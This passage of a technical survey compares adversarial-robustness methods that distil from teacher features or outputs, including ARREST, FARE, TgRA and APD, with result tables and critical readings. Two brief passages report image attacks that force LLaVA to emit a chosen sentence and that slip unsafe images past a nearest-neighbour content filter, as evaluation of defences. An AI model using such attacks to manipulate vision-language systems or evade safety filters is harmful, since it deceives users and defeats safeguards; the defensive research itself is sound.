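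Researchers still dispute how much this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, since generally useful features should be enough for learning good representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points to adversarial examples that don't use such features and come from blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. A student with different weights won't necessarily share its teacher's blind spots, but it may learn the same non-robust features if doing so lowers the loss.

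Whether the loss does so depends on which images it uses, as a simple example shows. Suppose one of the teacher's features is $r+bn$, where $r$ is a signal that no attack can change and $n$ is a signal, equal to $+1$ or $-1$, that an attack can flip. The student computes $r+cn$, and training determines $c$. Both $b$ and $c$ are nonnegative.

- On clean images, the squared error is $(b-c)^2$. The best choice is $c=b$, which copies the fragile signal in full.
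- On attacked images with the clean target, the squared error is $(b+c)^2$. The best choice is $c=0$, which ignores the fragile signal and leaves an error of $b^2$.

If the loss adds the two terms, with weight $\beta$ on the attacked one, the best $c$ is $b(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ for $\beta$ below 1, and 0 otherwise. Matching clean features on attacked images can therefore discourage the student from copying what an attacker exploits. It also leaves an error that training cannot remove, and training a real network to reduce that error may use up capacity.

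### ARREST

Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, use feature matching to limit the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training. Their method, ARREST, first trains a network normally. It keeps a frozen copy as the teacher and fine-tunes the original on attacked images for 20 epochs with the loss

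$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p(x')\big)+\lambda\,d\big(h(x'),\,h^t(x)\big),\qquad d(u,v)=1-\frac{|u\cdot v|}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

where $p$ is the student's output and $\lambda=50$. The distance $d$ depends only on the angle between the two feature vectors. The attack is ten-step PGD on the cross-entropy term alone.

The third component, noisy replay, measures how far the student's features on each clean image have moved from the teacher's. If the angle between them is more than about 30°, the student trains on the image with random noise of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel instead of an attack. Suzuki and colleagues use this only in the first ten epochs. They also tried replaying the clean image without noise, but robustness did not improve during fine-tuning.

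Their ablation on CIFAR-10 adds the components one at a time. Each middle cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between the student's and the standard network's features on clean test images.

| Training | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.71% / 44.19% | 87.14% / 44.04% | 0.255 |
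| Fine-tuning from the standard network | 84.08% / 45.36% | 87.54% / 48.74% | 0.753 |
| Fine-tuning + feature term | 85.11% / 46.01% | 88.52% / 50.20% | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning + noisy replay | 85.52% / 45.29% | 88.94% / 48.63% | 0.764 |
| All three (ARREST) | 86.63% / 46.14% | 90.24% / 50.20% | 0.901 |

With the larger network, ARREST improved robustness by 6.2 points over plain adversarial training, but 4.7 of those points came from starting with the standard network's weights. The feature term added 1.5 points of robustness and 1.0 of clean accuracy, and noisy replay then added 1.7 points of clean accuracy. With ResNet-18, the feature term again added a point of clean accuracy but only 0.65 points of robustness.

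The baseline also makes the total gain look larger than it is. Yang, Kong and Kim's plain adversarial training, with the same architecture and no teacher, was 3.8 points more robust than ARREST. ARREST's advantage is in clean accuracy. It beats the TRADES model that Cui and colleagues tested with $\beta=1$ by 1.6 points in clean accuracy and 2.1 points in robustness, so it does better than just giving less weight to robustness.

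Suzuki and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results on the sum of clean and robust accuracy, where ARREST scored 140.44 and LBGAT 140.40. LBGAT was two points more robust, and ARREST was two points more accurate on clean images. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where ARREST reached 73.05% clean and 24.32% robust accuracy, and LBGAT reached 70.25% and 26.73%.

They use the similarity scores in the last column to explain the benefit. In their view, adversarial training from scratch produces features that are unsuitable for clean images, while ARREST preserves the good ones. The score of 0.255 for plain adversarial training is weak evidence for this, because two networks that start from different random weights can encode the same information in different coordinates, so even two standard networks might score low. The differences among the fine-tuned networks are more informative, since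 all of them started from the teacher's weights.

Suzuki and colleagues found that matching features gave higher clean and robust accuracy than matching logits or attention maps. With feature matching, the WRN-34-10 reached 88.52% clean and 50.20% robust accuracy. Replacing the feature term with LBGAT's logit matching gave 87.45% and 49.62%, and replacing it with attention maps, which summarise where in the image the features are strong, gave 87.70% and 49.05%. All three targets improved robustness over fine-tuning alone, but only features clearly improved clean accuracy too.

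### FARE

ARREST still needs labels for its cross-entropy term. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) drop that term in *Robust CLIP*. Their method, FARE, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder with feature matching alone, using the worst-case squared distance given at the start of this section as the loss.

The student starts as a copy of CLIP, and the teacher is a frozen copy of the original CLIP. At each training step, PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the student's features furthest from the teacher's features on the clean image. The update then reduces that distance. The loss uses neither labels nor CLIP's text encoder.

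Keeping the features close also preserves CLIP's ability to classify with text, which depends on the cosine similarity between the image's features and each class's text features $u$. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that fine-tuning can change this similarity by no more than

$$\big|\cos(h(x),u)-\cos(h^t(x),u)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|h(x)-h^t(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|h(x)\|_2,\,\|h^t(x)\|_2\big)}$$

The inequality holds for any two vectors, so it also applies when the student receives an attacked image. Suppose "cat" has a similarity of 0.25 to a clean picture and "dog" has 0.20. An attack cannot reverse their order if it changes each similarity by less than 0.025, and the bound guarantees this when the features move by less than 1.25% of their length. Real students are unlikely to match the clean features that closely, but they don't need to, because most changes to the features do not point from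 one class towards another.

The main comparison is with TeCoA, an earlier method that adversarially fine-tunes CLIP with ImageNet labels and a cross-entropy loss. Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in it. TeCoA trains only against the text features of ImageNet's classes, so it may distort others. Its loss also depends only on the angle between feature vectors, so their length can change, which can harm systems such as LLaVA that use CLIP's features without normalising them.

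Both methods trained CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder on ImageNet for two epochs, which took about 0.2% of the compute needed to train the original. The tests used the first two attacks in AutoAttack. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then under attack at 2/255 and 4/255.

| Encoder | Training budget | ImageNet | Average of 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 74.9 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 73.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
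| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2 / 62.3 / 37.3 | 60.0 / 43.6 / 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2 / 46.1 / 16.6 | 67.0 / 43.1 / 20.5 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2 / 60.6 / 44.3 | 54.2 / 42.3 / 31.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4 / 52.4 / 33.3 | 61.1 / 45.9 / 32.4 |

FARE used a teacher with no robustness to train a substantially robust student. On ImageNet, though, labels were a better target than the teacher's clean features. TeCoA trains on labels, and its encoder trained at 4/255 was 4.8 points more accurate than FARE's on clean images and 11 points more accurate under attack at 4/255.

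FARE did better on the other datasets, mainly in clean accuracy, where it led by about seven points at either training budget. The gap was largest for specialised classes that ImageNet covers poorly. On car models, FARE trained at 4/255 scored 63.8% and TeCoA 37.9%. However, FARE training reduced clean accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, from 62.6% to 18.3%.

FARE's lead in robustness on these datasets is less secure. At 4/255, it was only 0.5 points, and nearly all of that came from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images. FARE's encoder scored about 50% on PCAM with or without an attack, which is what a classifier that always gave the same answer would score. Without PCAM, FARE and TeCoA both score about 31%. The 3.6-point lead at 2/255 doesn't depend on PCAM.

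Feature matching has a clearer advantage when another system uses the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the language model, and averaged the model's scores on two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks. With the original CLIP, the average fell from 76.2 to 1.0 under attacks with a perturbation size of 4/255. With encoders trained at that perturbation size, it fell from 55.2 to 24.0 for TeCoA and from 65.0 to 26.3 for FARE.

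In another test, an attacker tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence word for word, such as advice to sell one's stocks. The attack used six target sentences, 25 images for each, and 10,000 steps per image, with perturbations of up to 4/255. It succeeded every time when LLaVA used the original CLIP and never when it used FARE trained at 4/255.

### DINO and perceptual similarity

Because FARE needs only an image encoder, it also works for models without a text encoder. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, applied it to DINOv2 and its predecessor DINO at a budget of 4/255. They measured how well the features agree with human judgments of similarity. In each test, a person has decided which of two images looks more like a reference image, and the encoder's choice is the image whose features are closer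 to the reference's. The attack alters the reference image. The tests come from NIGHTS, which contains synthetic images that differ in properties such as pose and number of objects, and BAPPS, which contains small patches with different kinds of distortion.

| Encoder (ViT-B/16) | NIGHTS clean / attacked | BAPPS clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2% / 1.1% | 71.5% / 0.1% |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9% / 72.2% | 74.4% / 23.7% |
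| CLIP | 85.1% / 0.0% | 68.3% / 0.1% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% / 71.5% | 74.1% / 19.3% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 91.9% / 79.4% | 74.0% / 27.8% |

The robust encoders agreed with people more often than the originals did, even on clean images. Croce and colleagues report that DINOv2 improved as well. On BAPPS, where guessing would score 50%, the attack could still reverse most judgments.

A student that reproduced DINO's clean features perfectly would also reproduce its similarity judgments, so this gain must come from where the student departs from the teacher. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features, which people don't perceive, and so gives more weight to the features they do perceive. In the invented example above, the fragile signal likewise drops out even though the target contains it. TeCoA doesn't try to preserve CLIP's features, and its encoder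 did even better on NIGHTS.

The robust encoders' advantage on clean images is partly that they work well without fine-tuning. After Croce and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders on NIGHTS, DINO scored 94.5% on clean images and its robust version 95.0%. Under attack, the robust version still scored much higher, at 78.2% compared with 3.6% for DINO.

They also built a simple filter for pornographic images, which gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour in a reference set. With a convolutional CLIP encoder, the filter recognised 91.6% of unsafe images, but only 4.2% after an attack at 8/255 designed to make them pass as safe. With the FARE version of the encoder, it recognised 92.2% before the attack and 75.0% after.

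Pulfer and colleagues also train towards DINOv2's clean features, but they leave its weights unchanged. They add ten learned vectors, called robustness tokens, to the sequence of image patches. Training maximises the cosine similarity to the original features on both clean and attacked images, and uses only 1,600 ImageNet images. Across eight versions of DINOv2, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from below 1% to between 30.5% and 69.9%, and clean accuracy fell by about half a point on average. These figures aren't comparable with FARE's, because Pulfer and colleagues assume that the tokens stay secret and so attack the original DINOv2, not the protected one. An attacker who learned the tokens might do much better.

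### Standard teachers in certified training

The evidence so far comes from attacks, which give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test images for which a program called a verifier proves that the network predicts the correct class at every point within the perturbation budget. The two bounds can be far apart. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adversarially trained a network that scored 73.26% under AutoAttack at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images it checked.

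Certified training makes proofs easier by including guaranteed bounds in the loss. De Palma uses interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could take for any allowed perturbation, layer by layer. If $\underline h_i$ and $\overline h_i$ are these bounds for the student's $i$-th feature, then

$$\sum_i \max\Big\{\big(\underline h_i(x)-h^t_i(x)\big)^2,\ \big(\overline h_i(x)-h^t_i(x)\big)^2\Big\}$$

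is at least as large as the FARE loss. PGD gives a value that is at most as large. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, moves between the two by replacing each bound with a mix of $1-\alpha$ parts the feature on the attacked image and $\alpha$ parts the bound.

Suppose the teacher's clean feature is 0.8, the student's feature under attack is 0.6, and the student's feature is guaranteed to stay between −0.5 and 1.5. The squared error is 0.04 using the attack alone and at most 1.69 using the bounds alone. With $\alpha=0.1$, the mixed range is 0.49 to 0.69 and the largest squared error is about 0.10. The student therefore has to match the teacher and keep its guaranteed range narrow. CC-Dist adds this error term to a certified training loss that uses the correct labels, whereas FARE has no label term.

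De Palma proposed the method for adversarially trained teachers, then tested a standard teacher in an appendix. All the networks had the same seven-layer architecture, and the perturbation budget was 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Teacher | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.51% | 63.50% |
| Standard | 81.48% | 62.52% |
| Adversarially trained | 81.55% | 64.60% |

Both teachers raised clean accuracy by about two points. The adversarially trained teacher also raised certified accuracy by 1.1 points, while the standard teacher lowered it by 1.0. De Palma concludes that a robust teacher is a "key requirement" for successful distillation, even though the loss uses the teacher's features only on clean images.

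This is good evidence that one teacher can be more useful than another because of what its clean features contain, as Ilyas and colleagues' account would predict, but weaker evidence that a standard teacher makes the student easier to attack. The standard-teacher result comes from a single run, which weighted the feature term by 2 divided by the number of features, whereas the main experiments used 5. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because the 95% confidence interval for average certified accuracy was only ±0.25 points over six runs without a teacher.

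A more serious limitation is that De Palma doesn't report this student's accuracy under AutoAttack. For the student of the adversarially trained teacher, AutoAttack accuracy was about six points higher than certified accuracy. A one-point drop in certified accuracy could therefore mean that the student was less robust, or only that its robustness was harder to prove. The standard teacher was trained on the same images as the student, so the experiment doesn't test whether an encoder trained on far more data would do better.

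Two of De Palma's other comparisons, both with adversarially trained teachers at 2/255, support design choices also used in FARE and ARREST. Matching features gave higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy (64.60% vs. 63.65%) than matching logits. Running the teacher on the clean image was slightly better than running it on the attacked one (64.60% vs. 64.15%).

### Students the same size as their teachers

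In ARREST, FARE and the DINO experiments, the student has the same architecture as the teacher and starts with its weights. Their feature dimensions therefore agree, and the student matches the teacher perfectly on clean images before fine-tuning begins. Training only has to extend that match to attacked images without losing too much of it on clean ones. A small network learning from a large one would first have to learn the features, possibly through a projection, and might lack the capacity to represent them all. FARE's success is therefore weak evidence that CLIP's features would make good targets for a much smaller student.

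De Palma ran a preliminary test in which teacher and student had different architectures, though the teachers were robust. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a seven-layer student learned either from a teacher with its own architecture or from a deeper ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 was more accurate than the other teacher, both on clean images (50.90% against 47.18%) and under 40-step PGD (39.98% against 36.07%). However, its student had lower clean accuracy (43.03% against 44.08%) and lower certified accuracy (26.09% against 27.40%). Without a teacher, the student reached 41.28% clean and 26.53% certified accuracy, so the ResNet-18 improved only its clean accuracy. De Palma trained the ResNet-18 for 30 epochs and the other teacher for 100, and suggests that longer training might make the ResNet-18 more useful.

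## Fine-tuning a pretrained model towards clean predictions

ARREST and FARE start the student with the weights of an ordinary pretrained model. These weights hold a lot of useful knowledge, but adversarial training can keep the student from using it. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet et al., 2025) adversarially fine-tuned six such models on five small datasets, using labels and no teacher. Some of the models learned almost nothing. Each cell in the table below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under a ten-step adaptive PGD attack at 4/255.

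| Pretrained model | Dataset | Full budget from the start | Budget raised gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT | Car models | 4.90% / 3.00% | 86.70% / 58.60% |
| Swin Transformer | Aircraft variants | 7.70% / 4.80% | 73.80% / 32.00% |
| Swin Transformer | Caltech256 (general objects) | 79.97% / 57.16% | 85.43% / 56.39% |

Ordinary fine-tuning starts to learn the new classes in the first epoch. When models were fine-tuned for 50 epochs against attacks of size 4/255, learning began around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on the cars and after epoch 30 on the aircraft. Final accuracy was worse when learning began later. Ngnawé and colleagues instead train without attacks for 12 epochs, increase the perturbation size steadily until epoch 37, and use the full size after that. This improved clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, although using a fixed size throughout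 still gave higher robust accuracy in nine of them. So the failure of plain adversarial fine-tuning doesn't show that a teacher is necessary.

### TRADES without labels

The gradual schedule still needs labels. Bianchettin and colleagues consider a model already trained to recognise its classes that now has to work in new conditions, such as with a noisier camera. The only images available from the new environment are unlabelled, and no robust model is available.

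The simplest solution is to replace the labels in TRADES with a teacher's output on the clean image, as Low Temperature Distillation does. With $q$ for the teacher's class probabilities and $p$ for the student's, this unlabelled baseline, TRADES-U, minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

Teacher-guided Robust Adaptation (TgRA) also uses the teacher's clean output in the adversarial term:

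$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The attack also changes, from moving the student's output away from the student's own clean output in TRADES-U to moving it away from the teacher's clean output in TgRA.

The teacher and student start as copies of the pretrained model, but the teacher never trains on attacked images. Its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using the statistics of each batch, stay active so that it can adjust to the new conditions.

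### The moving reference

Bianchettin and colleagues explain the advantage of TgRA by comparing the gradients of the two adversarial terms. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the student's output on $x$ with respect to its weights. If the attacked image stays fixed during the update, the gradient for TRADES-U is

$$J(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_{p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p'\big)\;+\;J(x')^{\top}\,\nabla_{p'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p'\big)$$

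with $p=p(x)$ and $p'=p(x')$. The first part changes the student's output on the clean image, and the second changes its output on the attacked image. For TgRA the first part disappears, because the reference $q$ does not depend on the student's weights:

$$J(x')^{\top}\,\nabla_{p'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p'\big)$$

The earlier three-class example shows how much the extra part matters at the start of fine-tuning. The student is still a copy of the teacher, so both give the clean picture (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) for cat, dog and truck. An attack moves the student's output to (0.30, 0.60, 0.10). The adversarial terms of the two methods then have the same value, 0.340, but different gradients with respect to the student's logits:

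| Method | Gradient on the attacked picture | Gradient on the clean picture |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES-U | (−0.40, 0.35, 0.05) | (0.36, −0.30, −0.05) |
| TgRA | (−0.40, 0.35, 0.05) | (0, 0, 0) |

Both methods push the attacked picture's output back towards "cat". TRADES-U also pushes the clean picture's output towards "dog", almost as strongly, because moving either output towards the other brings them closer to agreement. One descent step of size 1 on the clean logits would reduce the probability of "cat" from 70% to 56%. The clean term does not counteract this at first, because its gradient is zero while the student and teacher agree. Raising $\beta$ scales up the whole adversarial term, including its push on the clean picture's output.

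Ordinary TRADES has the same extra part, but it matters more here because a non-robust student's output changes drastically under attack, so the gradients are large and the clean predictions start to drift early. In Bianchettin and colleagues' training curves, TRADES-U loses a lot of clean accuracy in the first epochs and recovers slowly.

The analysis treats the clean and attacked outputs as if they could change independently. In a real network the same weights produce both, so TgRA's updates for attacked images also change the clean predictions. On ImageNet, TgRA's clean accuracy, too, dropped in the first epochs before recovering. Teacher anchoring keeps the target fixed, but only the clean term keeps the student's clean output close to it.

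### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Bianchettin and colleagues first trained a WideResNet-34 normally for 200 epochs. They then fine-tuned a copy for 30 epochs on the same training images, without their labels, using five-step attacks at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD and under Square Attack.

| $\beta$ | TgRA | TRADES-U |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 88.22 / 46.39 / 53.18 | 79.06 / 45.50 / 46.94 |
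| 8 | 87.95 / 46.87 / 53.29 | 76.12 / 44.93 / 45.48 |
| 10 | 88.11 / 47.30 / 53.63 | 73.49 / 43.67 / 43.67 |
| 12 | 87.89 / 47.47 / 53.55 | 66.65 / 39.32 / 38.52 |

Doubling $\beta$ lowered TRADES-U's clean accuracy by 12.4 points and its accuracy under PGD by 6.2 points. TgRA's clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, and its accuracy under PGD rose by 1.1. These results match the prediction from the gradient analysis. At $\beta=6$, though, TgRA led by only 0.9 points under PGD, and its main advantage was in clean accuracy.

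Most of TgRA's lead over TRADES in clean accuracy seems to come from having a fixed target for attacked images. Ordinary TRADES with $\beta=6$, which uses labels, reached 79.22% clean and 45.68% robust accuracy. This is practically the same as TRADES-U, so replacing the labels in the clean term made no difference. Plain adversarial fine-tuning, which uses the label as a fixed target for attacked images, reached 86.83% and 43.76%. The teacher had already trained on these images with their labels, so its outputs on them were probably close to one-hot. TgRA gained 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 2.6 points of robust accuracy over plain adversarial fine-tuning.

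The fine-tuned students were also less robust than a model trained from scratch can be. Cui and colleagues' WRN-34-10, trained with plain adversarial training on labels, was over five points more accurate under 20-step PGD than any of these students.

To imitate new conditions, Bianchettin and colleagues added noise, blur and colour changes to both the training and test images. At the stronger of two settings and $\beta=12$, TgRA reached 63.16% clean and 34.18% robust accuracy, compared with 46.70% and 23.28% for TRADES-U. An earlier workshop paper by Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo, *Robust Domain Adaptation through Teacher-Guided Adversarial Training*, includes a variant for when each image also has an undamaged version. The teacher receives the undamaged image, while the student trains on a mixture of damaged and undamaged ones. With $\beta=6$, this variant reached 72.72% accuracy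 on damaged test images without an attack and 34.79% under PGD, compared with 64.19% and 33.18% for the normal method. Better inputs for the teacher seem to help the student's clean accuracy much more than its robustness, although the student's training images also changed.

None of these tests used the full AutoAttack. The third attack, PGN, was weaker than PGD against these students, leaving TgRA with 54.77% at $\beta=6$. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it would probably have fooled the TgRA students more often than PGD did if gradient masking had been protecting them. It fooled them less often, which is some evidence against gradient masking.

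However, PGD can greatly overstate the robustness of models fine-tuned this way. Another method, TGA-ZSR, fine-tunes CLIP on attacked images and uses the original CLIP to guide which parts of the image the student attends to. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained it from its released code and measured an average accuracy of 37.93% under ten-step PGD at 1/255, the best of the existing methods they tested. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.07%.

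### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet experiments used half of the validation set for fine-tuning and the other half for testing. These images were new to the pretrained models, so the teacher could not have memorised their labels. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD on images without added noise or blur. The budget is the same in training and testing.

| Model and budget | $\beta$ | TgRA | TRADES-U |
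|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 2 | 67.94 / 30.86 | 68.64 / 25.38 |
| | 6 | 64.13 / 33.88 | 64.03 / 29.60 |
| | 12 | 62.50 / 34.47 | 53.12 / 30.89 |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 2 | 60.94 / 12.97 | 63.94 / 13.06 |
| | 6 | 56.13 / 16.30 | 57.71 / 13.03 |
| | 12 | 51.27 / 17.24 | 42.80 / 16.52 |
| ViT-B/16, 2/255 | 6 | 71.92 / 39.34 | 67.03 / 40.08 |
| | 8 | 71.70 / 39.62 | 66.01 / 40.37 |
| | 12 | 71.04 / 39.50 | 61.45 / 37.10 |

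TgRA was clearly better for ResNet-50 at 2/255. At 4/255, the TRADES-U baseline had higher clean accuracy for every $\beta$ except 12, and at $\beta=2$ it also had higher robust accuracy. But the same $\beta$ gives each method a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. At 4/255, TgRA with $\beta=4$ reached 56.89% clean and 16.06% robust accuracy, both higher than TRADES-U with $\beta=10$ (55.10% and 13.77%). The baseline's advantage is at the high end of clean accuracy, where it reached 63.94% and no TgRA result matched it.

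With ViT-B/16, TRADES-U was about 0.7 points more robust than TgRA at $\beta=6$ and $\beta=8$, but about five points less accurate on clean images. Its clean accuracy again fell as $\beta$ rose, while TgRA's hardly changed. TgRA was more sensitive to $\beta$ with ResNet-50, and at 4/255 its clean accuracy fell by almost ten points between $\beta=2$ and $\beta=12$. The claim that TgRA is insensitive to $\beta$ therefore holds well for CIFAR-10 and ViT-B/16 but only partly for ResNet-50.

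### Learning from few images

In a harder CIFAR-10 experiment, the student trained on half of the test set (5,000 images) and was tested on the other half. It had a tenth as many training images as in the main experiment, and the pretrained network had not been trained on them. With $\beta=6$, TgRA's clean accuracy fell from 88.22% in the main experiment to 73.46%, and its robust accuracy fell from 46.39% to 28.54%. TRADES-U fell to 66.42% clean and 13.70% robust accuracy. Both conditions changed at once, so the results don't separate their effects.

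Bianchettin and colleagues also compared TgRA with methods that use the labels of these images. MART is adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images, and DKL is the decoupled version of KL divergence from Cui, Tian and colleagues. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD (with 20 steps for CIFAR-10 and at 2/255 for ImageNet).

| Method | Labels | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
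|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial fine-tuning | Yes | 70.52 / 16.84 | 63.13 / 25.89 |
| TRADES | Yes | 60.28 / 11.58 | 55.76 / 27.87 |
| MART | Yes | 89.00 / 9.48 | 52.21 / 28.81 |
| DKL | Yes | 66.14 / 25.54 | 67.15 / 23.88 |
| TRADES-U | No | 67.82 / 15.68 | 64.03 / 29.60 |
| TgRA | No | 74.38 / 32.28 | 64.13 / 33.88 |

TgRA was the most robust in both settings, by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on ImageNet, without using any ground-truth labels. This is much better evidence that the teacher helps than the main CIFAR-10 result. When there are few images for fine-tuning, the teacher's soft labels can pass on some of what it learned from its much larger training set, which ground-truth labels for a few thousand images can't do. Bianchettin and colleagues also suggest that some of the methods that used labels overfitted to the attacked images.

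The comparison favours TgRA in some ways, though. TgRA's CIFAR-10 scores match its runs with $\beta=12$, its most robust setting, while TRADES and MART used $\beta=6$. With $\beta=6$, TgRA would still lead DKL by three points. MART's results are erratic enough to suggest poor tuning. In the experiment with the full training set, it scored 82.27% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy on mildly altered CIFAR-10 images. The comparison also leaves out Ngnawé and colleagues' gradual schedule, the obvious labelled method to try on a non-robust pretrained model.

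Fine-tuning with more images helped TgRA on ImageNet, though not steadily. At 4/255, ResNet-50's robust accuracy rose from 16.84% to 20.90% as the share of the validation set used for fine-tuning grew from 50% to 90%. At 2/255, it peaked at 38.22% with 80% of the images and fell to 34.56% with 90%.

In all these experiments, the teacher had the same size and pretraining as the student. The results show that an ordinary model can guide a copy of itself towards robustness, but not whether a larger or better-trained teacher would help more.

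### Adversarial Prompt Distillation

TgRA changes all the student's weights. *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (APD, 2024) instead adapts CLIP with learnable prompts, which are vectors added to a network's input and tuned by gradient descent. APD uses 16 of these vectors at each of 12 layers in the text encoder, and does the same in the image encoder. CLIP's own weights don't change, so training fits few parameters and can work with 16 labelled images per class.

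Both teacher and student are copies of the same CLIP model. The student learns to match its output on an attacked image to the teacher's output on the clean version. The teacher's prompts are also trained on labeled clean images, with a second loss term, weighted 0.2, that adjusts them using feedback from the student. This resembles the co-trained teacher in LBGAT, described earlier.

The first version of the paper tested the method on eight datasets, and a later version extended this to 11. The table gives averages over the original eight for CLIP's ViT-B/16, with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. APT-VL tunes the same two sets of prompts adversarially without a teacher, and FAP-VL is the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

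| Method | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT-VL | 72.26% | 43.90% | 40.09% |
| FAP-VL | 73.36% | 44.68% | 41.29% |
| APD | 75.71% | 47.50% | 42.88% |

APD's lead over FAP-VL shrank from 2.8 points under PGD to 1.6 under AutoAttack. Much of that drop comes from the EuroSAT satellite images, where APD scored 44.9% under PGD but only 24.8% under AutoAttack. Without EuroSAT, its lead is between 1.0 and 1.2 points under either attack. On ImageNet, its lead under AutoAttack was just 0.2 points. Overall, APD is slightly more robust than FAP-VL, with a slightly larger gain in clean accuracy.

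Most of the robust accuracy comes from the prompts in the image encoder. With text prompts alone, robust accuracy was 0.45%, because the attack still changed the image's features as easily as before. Image prompts alone gave 43.78%, and adding text prompts raised this to 47.50%.

The APD paper also tests attacks that exploit the teacher. One increased both the student's cross-entropy with the label and its divergence from the teacher's clean output, and another attacked both models at once. The student scored 48.16% against the first and 47.39% against the second, about the same as under ordinary PGD. The paper attributes this to the non-robust teacher adding noisy gradients to the attack. AutoAttack, which does not use the teacher, was more effective than either.

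In an ablation, the teacher was tuned on clean images and then frozen. Its student did only slightly better than one trained without a teacher, so most of the benefit came from letting the teacher adapt to the student. In the LBGAT experiments, too, teachers that adapted to the student did better than frozen ones. Robustness peaked when feedback from the student had a weight of 0.2. Above 0.4, the teacher became so inaccurate on clean images that both of the student's scores fell. The results for frozen teachers make using a large pretrained model as it is look less promising.

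APD also worked with other sizes of CLIP, including the larger ViT-L/14, where it raised robust accuracy under PGD from APT-VL's 69.48% to 73.10%, almost the same gain as with ViT-B/16. The teacher and student were both larger, so this doesn't show what a larger teacher contributes. Without any teacher, robust accuracy rose from 43.90% with ViT-B/16 to 69.48% with ViT-L/14, which suggests that the student's own size matters far more. *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* leaves the choice of the most effective teacher to future work.

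### PMG-AFT and the attacked image

Pre-trained Model Guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning (PMG-AFT) also uses the original CLIP to guide a copy of itself, but runs it on the attacked image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tune CLIP's image encoder with the loss

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y,p(x')\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,q(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

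where $q$ is the frozen original CLIP and $\alpha=\beta=1$. The first term alone is TeCoA, the labelled method that served as FARE's main competitor. The second compares the two models' outputs on the same attacked image, and the third is a self-consistency term like the one in TRADES.

By the earlier argument, the second term should teach the student some of CLIP's mistakes. Wang and colleagues added the terms one at a time, fine-tuning on TinyImageNet and averaging over 16 datasets:

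| Loss | Clean | Robust (ten-step PGD, 1/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Label only (TeCoA) | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| + original CLIP on the attacked image | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| + student's own clean output | 55.72% | 32.04% |

Guidance from the original CLIP raised clean accuracy by 11.3 points and robustness by only 1.5. The self-consistency term added 3.6 points of robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6. CLIP's guidance therefore mainly kept the student from losing what it had learned in pretraining. CLIP's mistakes may do little harm here because the label term counteracts them, and because a small attack aimed at the student won't always fool the original model.

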